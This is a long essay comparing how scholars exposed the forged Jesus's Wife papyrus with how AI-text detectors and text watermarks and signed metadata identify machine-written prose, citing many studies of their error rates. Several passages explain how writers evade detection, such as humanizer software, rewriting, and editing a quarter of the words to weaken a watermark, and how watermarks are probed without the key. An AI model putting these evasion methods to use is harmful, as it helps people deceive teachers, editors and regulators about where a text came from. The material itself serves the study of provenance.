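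The most specific clue is a missing letter in line 1. Coptic normally has an "m" before "life" in this sentence to mark it as the object of the verb. The Nag Hammadi manuscript has the "m", but the fragment does not. The letter is also missing from an early version of Grondin's interlinear edition, a file with an English translation beneath the Coptic, which he put online in 2002. Leaving out the "m" is rare in Coptic but not unknown, so on its own it could be a scribe's slip or an unusual choice. It is harder to explain as a coincidence when a file that anyone could download has the same omission.

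### King's reply

King accepted that the fragment resembled Thomas but not that this made it modern. She replied to Leo Depuydt that dependence on Thomas "would not necessarily indicate fabrication in the modern period", because ancient writers often reused one another's work. She was right that they did. As McGrath (2019) points out in *Learning from Jesus' Wife*, Matthew's Gospel shares a great deal of wording with Mark's, and nobody calls it a forgery for that reason.

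Gathercole answered that the Coptic texts agree too closely for the borrowing to have happened in Greek. King had suggested that someone composed the text in Greek, perhaps in the second century. If that author had borrowed from Thomas in Greek, two translators would later have put the two works into Coptic independently, and they would often have chosen different words, spellings and constructions.

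The borrowing therefore had to happen in Coptic, from a copy of Thomas almost identical to the Nag Hammadi manuscript. Generations of copying in Greek, a translator's many choices and further copying in Coptic had shaped that manuscript's text, so a near-identical copy would be surprising. The Nag Hammadi manuscript was probably buried in a jar, and one commenter on Evangelical Textual Criticism reckoned that it had been in the ground for about 400 years by the time the fragment's papyrus was made.

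A forger copying from Grondin's file would explain both the missing "m" and the muddled verb in line 6. It is also possible that a lost twin of the manuscript survived into the seventh or eighth century, and that its reader dropped the "m" at the same point as Grondin's file and muddled the verb, but a defender would have to suppose all of these things.

This evidence was more persuasive than an expert's impression of the handwriting because it pointed to particular sources that other people could check. Even someone who cannot read Coptic can put a photograph of the John fragment beside Thompson's pages and compare the shapes at the line breaks. (Invented citations in an AI-written report are open to a similar check, since a reader can look for the work cited.)

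### Signs that prove little

Other objections to the Jesus's Wife fragment were much weaker. Some scholars' first reaction was that a text in which Jesus mentions his wife was too good to be true. The manuscript of the Gospel of Philip is ancient, but McGrath argues that these scholars would have said the same of it if it had first come to light today through a dealer. In that text Jesus loves Mary Magdalene more than the other disciples and often kisses her, though a hole in the manuscript has removed the word for where.

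McGrath is also unconvinced by the argument that the fragment seemed to be pieced together from other gospels, since the same is true of many authentic texts. His criticism is fair if the argument is only that the fragment is a pastiche, but it does not weaken the case from Thomas, which depends on a particular manuscript and a particular online error.

Scholars can also ask whether anyone in antiquity is known to have held the view in the text. King cited the Gospel of Philip as another text in which Jesus is married. Gathercole disagrees, because Philip calls Mary Jesus's "companion" and never his "wife", although it uses the ordinary Coptic word for "wife" elsewhere. If he is right, the Jesus's Wife fragment would be the only known early Christian text to say outright that Jesus was married. That is a reason for caution, but much early Christian writing is lost, and a genuine discovery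 may well contain something new.

### Working in public

Most of this work first appeared on blogs, where scholars could correct and extend one another's arguments within days. NASSCAL's *Gospel of Jesus’ Wife*, an online bibliography, lists more than fifty posts about the fragment on Mark Goodacre's blog alone. Askeland called the 2012 debate about Thomas a "crowd-sourced discussion".

The John fragment shows how fast textual checks could be. Malcolm Choat and Gregg Schwendner found the photographs, and Askeland published his comparison on 24 April 2014, about two weeks after Harvard released its test results. Goodacre posted an illustration of the matching lines the next day. Hagen worked through the text on 27 April and read it with a Coptic group in Leipzig on 29 April.

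One of the group, Frederic Krueger, noticed that some letters seemed to have been written around a hole that was already there. Hagen described the first letter below the hole as half the normal height, the next as larger and the third as full size. Hagen wrote up the findings on 30 April, but the set of articles in *New Testament Studies* did not appear until June 2015.

The comments under Askeland's post also improved the argument, adding the point about the missing word "judge" and Grondin's reconstruction of the page. One commenter had made his own chart comparing the fragment with Codex Qau without noticing the unskipped line, and he admitted his embarrassment when he read about it.

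Working so quickly also caused problems, such as Askeland's overstatement about the ink. According to one commenter, DeConick thought the posts were coming too quickly. The commenter himself welcomed them because they helped him answer "attacks on Christianity". Askeland warned another commenter that he would delete any more hostile remarks. The web address of Askeland's post still contains the words "ugly sister in law", although "ugly" is no longer in the title. McGrath thinks the process worked well on the whole, but that scholars deserve no praise for a hasty judgement that later turns out to be right.

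Online editions also give forgers texts to copy. McGrath does not think restricting access would help, because forgers could always use printed books. He would prefer searchable databases of ancient texts, and suggests that a plagiarism checker covering Grondin's website might have flagged the Jesus's Wife fragment immediately. Such a search would find only transcribed texts, so a forger who copied from an obscure unpublished manuscript might still escape detection.

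## Judging prose by its style with AI-text detectors

Scholars exposed the John fragment by finding the printed book its forger had copied. A language model usually composes new sentences, so there is rarely a single source to find. Detectors are programs that instead use wording alone to estimate whether AI wrote a text. They check for a characteristic style, much as a palaeographer checks a scribe's handwriting for the style of a period.

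The best commercial AI-text detectors now flag almost no ordinary human prose and catch nearly all unaltered AI prose. They are much less reliable when a person and a model have both worked on a text, or when the model is new or is imitating a particular writer. Many people believe that detectors do not work, which was largely true in 2023.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and choosing among the likelier ones. The detector runs the disputed text through a language model, notes how probable each word was in its place, and combines the results into one figure, the perplexity:

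perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ that of the second, and n is the number of words. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if there were four equally likely words at each position. With probabilities of 1/4, 1/64, 1/4 and 1/64, it is 16. Low perplexity suggests that a text is AI-generated, because language models tend to produce probable words. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, the commercial detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the predictability of the words varies across a text.

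A passage can also look predictable to a language model because it was in the model's training data, as Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). This may be why a detector reported 98.7 per cent confidence in late 2022 that a passage Janelle Shane had written herself, for her 2019 book about AI, was machine-written.

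The makers of Pangram and Originality.ai each train a neural network on large numbers of texts known to be human or AI-written, so that it learns to tell them apart. Pangram's maker also looks for human passages that the network wrongly flags and retrains it on them. Nobody writes rules for the network, so even its maker cannot fully list what it responds to. Callison-Burch mentions the word "delve", frequent em dashes and ideas grouped in threes as typical clues, and says that detectors weigh such patterns across a whole piece.

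A trained detector can also learn quirks of its training texts instead of general features of AI language. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) examines this possibility. If all the AI essays in a training set had headings and none of the human ones did, the detector could score perfectly by checking for headings. Epoch AI removed titles and headings from its own test passages to avoid this kind of clue.

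Each method produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the detector reports AI. A higher threshold flags fewer human writers by mistake but misses more AI text.

Investigators can now also ask a general-purpose language model whether AI wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models one document at a time, with no tools or comparison texts, and asked who had written the prose and who had thought of the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right about the prose 55 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94 per cent of the time. In May 2026, critics mocked the magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The organisers cleared the author of misconduct. Desai and colleagues think Granta's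 method was premature by only a few months.

### From the failures of 2023 to current products

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues tried seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL language test. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an article on the mathematics of detection, reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-written because their English was simple. Only two essays were flagged by none of the detectors. After the researchers used AI to revise the essays, the average fell to 11.6 per cent.

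Writers still cite that study as evidence that detectors discriminate against non-native speakers, but it tested products from 2023. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. The detector identified virtually no essays as AI-written in the three admissions cycles before people could use ChatGPT. It was no more likely to wrongly flag international applicants, or those who had taken TOEFL or a similar test, than other applicants.

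This is good evidence because the essays came from real applicants and the early ones must have been written by people. But it covers only one programme, whose applicants may write more fluent English than the TOEFL candidates did. Isley and colleagues also counted only the verdicts that GPTZero gave with high confidence, and GPTZero's maker gave them free access.

Some detectors remain sensitive to fluency. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic texts from a professional editing service before and after a human edited them. Editing raised the AI scores of some detectors and lowered those of others, although the author and content had not changed. The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13 detectors. An accusation based on an AI detector therefore means little unless the accuser names the detector.

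### Accuracy on whole texts

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020. The passages came from news articles, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. They had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage, matched in content and length.

With each detector's threshold set at the middle of its scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.1 per cent and GPTZero 0.7 per cent. Pangram missed between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them, and GPTZero missed between 0.3 and 2.9 per cent. Originality.ai missed 2.7 per cent of the passages from Gemini 2.0 Flash but 37 per cent of those from Claude Opus 4. A free classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a much older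 model, flagged 95 per cent of the human passages.

Originality.ai did far better when Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre, missing at most 5 per cent of the AI passages in any genre. But they calculated those thresholds from the same passages they used to measure the errors. The best threshold for novels was also about a hundredth of the best one for product reviews, and a teacher or editor with one suspicious document could not know the right threshold in advance. The University of Chicago and Google's cloud research programme funded the work, and the two economists declared no conflicts of interest.

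Epoch AI, which does not sell detectors, tested the versions of the same three products available in June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before ChatGPT's release by 99 well-known writers of blogs, fiction and science. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from prompts of a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. They wrote another 297 after reading five passages by one of the 99 writers, with instructions to imitate that writer's style.

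| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientific prose missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

The three detectors missed between 10 and 18 per cent of the imitations. Scientific prose was the hardest for all three, and Pangram missed almost half of Gemini's scientific imitations. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, because no passage was part human and part AI. Counting "mixed" as a detection lowers Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10 to 6 per cent and GPTZero's from 11 to 9.

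A detector that wrongly flags one human passage in 200 would still have about a one in twelve chance of flagging none of 495, so a result of zero does not show that a detector never makes this error. The strength of a flag as evidence also depends on genre. Originality.ai flagged 16 of the 165 human fiction passages but only two of the 165 from blogs, and it caught nearly all the plain AI text in both genres. It was therefore about ten times as likely to flag a plain AI story as a human one, and about 80 times as likely to flag a plain AI blog post as a human one, though the second ratio is very rough because it rests on only two errors.

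Larger samples of human text give similar results for the best products. Desai and colleagues collected 9,687 English documents that they trusted to be human-written. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, prompted with a plain question, flagged one. Each caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts. One of the article's authors works for Pangram's maker, but the result does little to promote Pangram, since a general-purpose model did as well.

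Most of these tests are weakened by their use of public texts, which a detector's maker could have used for training. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human texts perfectly, but those texts came from a well-known benchmark. Desai and colleagues checked for this problem with news articles published after every model they tested had been released. The language models flagged as AI-generated between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the articles that Pangram classified as human. Nobody knows for certain who wrote those articles, so some of the flags may be correct.

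### When a new model comes out

A detector learns only from the models whose text it is trained on. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how detectors perform when new models appear. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018. They then trained detectors and set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of human abstracts.

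A detector trained on a model version's own rewrites typically caught 99.9 per cent of them. A detector trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85 per cent for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. The exceptions were GPT-5, for which it caught 26.6 per cent, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, for which it caught 3.8 per cent.

The reason seems to be vocabulary. For each pair of versions, the researchers compared how often each word appeared in the rewrites, using a measure that is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two share no words. The further apart two versions were, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed more from their nearest predecessors than any other version did. Detectors could also fail on older models, and those trained on the newest OpenAI models caught almost none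 of GPT-4's rewrites.

Collecting text from every version does not fully solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors and counted an abstract as AI-written if any of them flagged it, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 12 per cent of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged under 1 per cent of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

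They also tested Pangram, which the AI conference NeurIPS used to reject submissions in 2026. Version 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram has since released versions 4 and 4.1, which may have fixed this. Missing AI text is safer for honest authors than flagging human text, and a new model is more likely to cause the first error, provided that the detector's threshold protects human writing.

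Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* that unfamiliar models and unfamiliar kinds of text also weaken detectors that need no training, so measuring a text's predictability does not avoid the problem.

### Where false accusations return

The near-zero false positive rates for AI-text detectors come from tests on passages of at least a few hundred words of ordinary prose by one human author. The rates rise for documents that differ from those passages.

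A few sentences contain too little evidence of style for detectors to judge reliably. Jabarian and Imas found that, on passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5 per cent of human texts in one genre and GPTZero up to 3.3 per cent. Originality.ai rejected some of these passages as too short. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that accuracy also drops sharply on short exam responses. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told NPR that mistakes are most likely when there is little text to evaluate.

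A detector can wrongly flag more human writing when the text is unlike its test set. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used a free detector from Pangram's maker to estimate how much of the web is AI-written. They set its threshold to flag 1 per cent of human text in a standard test collection, then ran it on web pages archived before 2022, which language models almost certainly did not write. It flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered on certain websites, so the detector was probably reacting to page templates as well as to prose.

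Those rates are for the free detector, not the commercial product of the same name. Visokay and colleagues tested the commercial version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 early pages, and it flagged two. It flagged none of the 1,593 pages in that sample that the free version had flagged. A paid detector's accuracy figures therefore can't be assumed to hold for a free one.

In languages other than English, the larger problem is that detectors miss AI text. In a multilingual collection whose AI texts came mostly from 2023-era models, Pangram 4 caught 71 per cent of them and Pangram's free version caught 36 per cent. Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is, caught 15 per cent.

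In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) studied 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then asked a language model to improve the prose of each abstract. GPTZero flagged 38 per cent of the improved abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and Pangram flagged 64 per cent. For the improved abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 49 and 80 per cent.

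Whether these flags are errors depends on the rule the writer was supposed to follow. The ideas were the scientists' own, but a model had reworded the text, and its instructions allowed far more than grammar corrections. The flags would be correct at a journal that bans AI wording, but a journal that allows language help would be accusing people who had done nothing wrong. Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for the use of its software, but their conclusions about detectors are among the harshest.

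Pangram flagged 15 per cent of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, including 2 per cent of those in chemistry and 27 per cent of those in theology. Some of the scholars who wrote them probably used AI, so nobody can separate the false positives from the true ones. Pangram had flagged no theology abstracts from a decade earlier, so theological prose alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

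Detectors also differ in how much AI editing they count. Desai and colleagues treated any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model had changed only 2 per cent of the words. Pangram reports AI assistance only above a certain amount of change. Visokay and colleagues found that the free Pangram detector flagged 94 per cent of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, while Binoculars flagged 34 per cent. Either flagging or not flagging an essay could be defensible if its author had accepted a few suggested sentences.

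### Deliberate disguise

Writers who want to hide their use of AI can rewrite the text themselves or use software made for the purpose. Success varies by tool and by detector. Jabarian and Imas found that one such program defeated GPTZero at least about half the time but had little effect on Pangram. A year later, Karr and colleagues tried a different program, and more than 96 per cent of the AI-altered abstracts got past both detectors. They did not check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense.

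Rewriting by hand may be less effective at avoiding detection. In a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers, described by NPR, Pangram detected AI use in 37 of the 40 papers where a person had rewritten AI text. The sample was small, but it shows that revision does not always remove the model's style.

Detectors are unfair because writers can disguise their use of AI. Karr and colleagues point out that a student who openly uses AI to polish an essay is more likely to be caught than one who has it write the whole essay and then hides having done so. When a writer had a reason to hide AI use, a detector's failure to find it is therefore weak evidence of human authorship, just as a laboratory's failure to find signs of forgery is weak evidence that a papyrus is authentic.

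### Critics and the makers' replies

Patrick Traynor and colleagues at the University of Florida tested five popular commercial detectors on about 6,000 papers from security conferences held before ChatGPT, and on a counterpart to each paper written by language models. False positive rates ranged from 0.05 to 68.6 per cent and false negative rates from 0.3 to 99.6 per cent (University of Florida, *Watching the detectors*, 2026). Traynor concluded, "We really can't use them to adjudicate these decisions."

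The range reflects the market as a whole more than the best detectors. Two of the five performed well, which agrees with the other tests. A buyer who picked one of the others might accuse most honest authors or catch almost no cheats. Traynor objects that a trivial change in the instructions to the language model made the two good detectors much less reliable. This is a serious weakness in detecting cheats, but it does not increase the risk to honest authors, because the resulting errors are false negatives.

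In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (2026), the journalist Tim Requarth criticises the companies' behaviour. He notes that four Pangram employees helped to write a study of AI use in American newspapers, and that Spero publicly accused individual journalists based on his own product's verdicts. Requarth first argued that detectors were suitable only for estimating trends. He corrected himself in April 2026, after returning to the technical literature and calling independent computer scientists, and accepted that Pangram is "quite accurate on fully AI-generated text from major models".

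He still objects to accusing individuals on the basis of a score alone. He cites a Wall Street Journal columnist who ran three opinion pieces through Pangram and got different verdicts from those in the newspaper study. A new version of the software could explain the difference, since makers can update detectors without notice. An editor who keeps a verdict should therefore record the software version and the date.

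Detector makers are more cautious in their instructions than in their marketing. In its 2024 technical report, Pangram strongly discourages using its classifier "as a sole arbiter" of academic integrity. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, gives similar advice about its AI reports. Originality.ai's terms forbid using its output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on them. Spero maintains that Pangram detects "signals much deeper than surface-level style". The low error rates on human prose give his claim some support, but they do not show that the signals remain when someone deliberately disguises AI-generated text.

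Geng and Poibeau (2025) make a more fundamental criticism in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*. They argue that AI-generated text has no precise definition, because people edit what models produce and pick up habits from them. Readers therefore misunderstand detectors' accuracy figures, which apply only to the kinds of text tested.

Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, calls the idea behind such detection obsolete. He imagines two researchers, one who accepts a model's argument without checking it and another who works out the same argument in a long, critical dialogue with the model. Both then have the model write it up and get identical wording, so no detector could tell their texts apart. He also reports a few trials in which Pangram labeled unchanged sentences differently in different versions of a document, though he does not present these as a measure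 of its accuracy.

His argument is right for institutions that care how much thinking a person did, but it has less force where the rule concerns the wording itself, as when a magazine buys only prose that a human wrote. Desai and colleagues found that language models can often identify whose ideas a text contains, but when a person had retold a model's ideas in their own words, the leading commercial models identified the source in between 30 and 98 per cent of cases. This method would not help with Las Vergnas's researchers, whose final texts are the same.

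Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client's detectors had flagged a sample she had written herself. She now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to make her writing look more human. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion by the time Visokay and colleagues described the case. Running the texts through the same software again cannot settle either dispute.

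### How the method compares with palaeography

Palaeographers and AI-text detectors both depend on comparison texts of known origin. The papyrus P52 is hard to date because few dated papyri resemble it, and a detector trained only on text from older models fails on text from GPT-5. Both methods are also less reliable against good imitations, whether of an old script or of a living author's style.

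AI-text detectors are much easier to test than handwriting comparison. Specialists matched the handwriting of the two Coptic forgeries using a method with no known error rate, but researchers can run a detector on thousands of texts of known origin, repeat the test on another genre, and publish the errors.

Palaeographers have the advantage of studying handwriting that no longer changes. A contract dated to AD 153 will always be evidence of how one clerk wrote that year, and each new find gives them more to compare. A detector's test results start to become outdated as soon as a company releases another model. Scribal habits changed gradually, but language models' vocabulary can shift abruptly between versions.

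A palaeographer can also point to a particular letter as evidence, which colleagues can dispute, while most detectors give only a score. Language models do quote passages and explain their verdicts, but the explanations may not be the real reasons. In about a tenth of its explanations of fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the text was older than AI writing. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, its verdicts changed no more than when they simply asked it again.

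People who read for style are less reliable than the software. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge which essays AI had written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, an officer would have rated the AI essay more suspicious about 70 per cent of the time, against 50 by chance. Because the researchers used GPTZero's verdicts as the answer key, this figure measures only how far the officers agreed with the detector.

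A second opinion helps only if it is independent. Visokay and colleagues found that the free Pangram detector and Binoculars had almost entirely independent false positives on early web pages. But two products from Pangram's maker tended to miss the same AI texts, so consulting both is like asking two palaeographers who learned from the same handbook.

### Naming the model that wrote a text

Investigators sometimes want to know which model wrote a document, for example to compare the answer with the account records of a suspect who used only one service. Detectors such as Pangram are built to separate human from AI text, but the newest language models can often also identify which company's model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues collected short stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for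 98 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

For the other eight companies, the detectors were right at most 35 per cent of the time. They usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest that some companies may have trained their models on the output of others. A verdict of "Claude" therefore means Claude or another model that writes like it. Palaeographers have the same difficulty telling apart two scribes who had the same teacher.

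The 98 per cent figure is for identifying the company. Identifying the exact version is harder, and the version is usually needed to distinguish one user's account from another's. The texts were also written entirely by AI, so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy on a letter that someone has edited.

Language models can sometimes name a human author as well. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55 per cent of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews from 2020. This works for people whose writing was in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 could not name the author of any of 91 stories by unfamiliar writers, so the method is little help with a letter from an ordinary landlord or an essay by a first-year student.

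## Looking for watermarks and signed metadata

Detectors rely on habits of style that nobody put into the text on purpose. Some AI companies now also deliberately mark their models' output so they can recognise it later. For text they use a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. For images and some other files they also attach signed metadata, a cryptographically signed statement about how the file was made or edited. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2026. AI text can therefore now carry a trail, contrary to common belief, but the trail is easy to lose and usually only the company can check for it.

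### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At many points several tokens would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice, but a watermark makes it depend partly on a secret key.

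Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023):

1. For each new token, the software uses the key and the preceding text to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a "green list" of favoured tokens and a "red list" of the rest.
3. The software slightly raises the model's score for every token on the green list, and the model then chooses as usual.

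The lists change at every step, so "grey" may be on the green list in one sentence and on the red list in the next. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

Suppose that half of all words would be green by chance. In 200 words by a person who knows nothing of the key, the count will average 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.07. If a checker finds 130 green words, the count is

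(130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations

above the average. An ordinary text would reach 130 or more only about once in 75,000 times.

A shorter text with the same share of green words is much weaker evidence. In a 100-word text, chance would produce 65 or more green words about once in 570 times. Editing also weakens the evidence. If someone rewrites parts of the 200-word text and the count falls to 115, chance would produce a count at least that high about once in 50 times.

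The calculation treats each word as a separate coin toss. Repeated phrases break this assumption, because the key gives the same result each time the same words appear. The calculation also covers only one text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a threshold of four standard deviations, which wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000. A company that checked a million human texts at that threshold would wrongly flag about 30.

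A text watermark can only influence word choice where more than one word would fit. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Factual passages and computer code offer fewer such choices, so they carry a weaker signal than essays do.

### Google's SynthID and its published test

Google DeepMind extended its SynthID watermark to text in May 2024, and *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described the method that October. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. The model draws several candidates, and the software gives each one a 0 or a 1 based on a key and the few tokens before it. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and ties are broken at random. The winners compete in further rounds with new digits until one is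 left. A checker with the key averages the digits of the tokens in a text. The average is about one half in ordinary text and higher in watermarked text.

In the setting Google calls non-distortionary, the watermark does not change the probability of any single answer. Another setting gives a stronger signal but somewhat lowers the quality of the text.

Google tested the watermark's non-distortionary setting on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. Users who received watermarked answers gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at about the same rates as users who did not. This is good evidence that readers don't mind the watermark. The test did not measure how often a checker would recognise a Gemini text in circulation, which is what someone with a disputed document needs to know.

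*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, the check caught 39 per cent of the watermarked prose at 200 tokens (about 150 words). At 400 tokens it caught 56 per cent from one model and 59 per cent from the other. On computer code it did barely better than guessing. These figures are only a rough guide to Gemini, because the test scored texts by a simple average, whereas Google also distributes a trained detector, and a company may use stronger settings in its own products.

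OpenAI reports better results from its own tests of its method, textGrain. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), textGrain detected about 80 per cent of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95 per cent of 400-token ones, also with a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words cut the detection rate to 17 per cent.

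### Who watermarks text in late 2026

The three largest American developers each have a different policy. The table draws on Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a reply by Google on its developer forum, and the accounts by Rijo and by Nemecek and colleagues.

| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who can check a text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool for text |
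| Anthropic | Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 and several older ones, worldwide | Approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, and some business customers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU, phased in from October 2026; elsewhere only if a customer building on its models switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

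An essay that a student in Ohio copies from ChatGPT will normally have no watermark, but one copied by a student in Dublin may have one. Microsoft and Meta have signed the European code of practice on marking, but this does not establish that a particular model already marks its text. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave out the step that would add a watermark.

OpenAI had a working text watermark for some time before it used one, and in 2024 it explained why it was holding the method back. According to Nemecek and colleagues, its reasons were that people could easily remove the mark, that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at large scale, and that the burden would fall unevenly on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for help with writing. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI now calls text watermarking an early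 technology "with significant limitations".

Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's checker finds nothing in text from ChatGPT or Gemini. An investigator who doesn't know which model a writer used would have to apply to every company separately. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, was pleased that Europe had made marking compulsory but "disappointed" that the public had no effective way to check (Byrne, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, 2 December 2026).

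### Testing for a watermark without the key

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to check whether Claude models were watermarked without having the key. He asked a model the same kind of question thousands of times and looked for preferences that shifted with the preceding words. A published test of this kind detected the watermark in a model he had watermarked himself, but it found nothing in ten different set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. One possible reason is that the software leaves a passage unmarked if the same words have already appeared in the user's question. A small experiment on his own model showed that this would prevent the test from detecting a watermark that was still active.

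He then redesigned the test so that each model had to write out a forty-digit number, of which only the last digit varied, and pick one of four fruits. On Fable 5.1, the share of answers naming the fruit it picked most often differed by up to 57 percentage points depending on that digit. On Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had not yet marked in September, the difference was 7 and 12 points respectively. In November, after Anthropic had listed both as marked, the difference rose to 47 points on Sonnet 5, with a pattern much like Fable's, but only to 13 on Haiku 4.5.

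Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour, and the change in Sonnet 5 supports this. But his planned test was inconclusive, because Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests and refused some numbers more than others. An open model with no watermark also produced a difference of 59 points. His method also needs thousands of fresh answers from the model, so someone holding one suspicious letter cannot use it.

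### Signed metadata

Signed metadata works more like a sealed label than a pattern in the content. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its labels are called Content Credentials. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use it as well as AI companies. When a program creates or edits a file, it can:

1. write a short statement, such as that an AI model generated the image;
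2. compute a digital fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters the content;
3. sign the statement and the fingerprint with a private key, and store them inside the file.

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate, without the company's permission. The result doesn't depend on the document's length or on a threshold. Anthropic offers a free checker for files from Claude, and OpenAI has a public page for checking images and audio from its models.

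Converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can strip the metadata label without changing what a reader sees. OpenAI therefore also puts a SynthID watermark into its images. According to an OpenAI help page, the watermark may survive some of these changes but gives less context than the metadata. An auditor who suspects that a photographed receipt came from an image generator should ask for the original file, because a screenshot of it has probably lost the label.

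Signed metadata is of little use for copied text. If someone copies three paragraphs from a signed document into an e-mail, the signed statement stays in the original file. A text watermark is copied with the paragraphs because it is a pattern in the words themselves. It would survive even if someone printed the page and retyped it. But the e-mail may also contain the sender's own sentences, which dilute the pattern, and three short paragraphs may be too little text to test.

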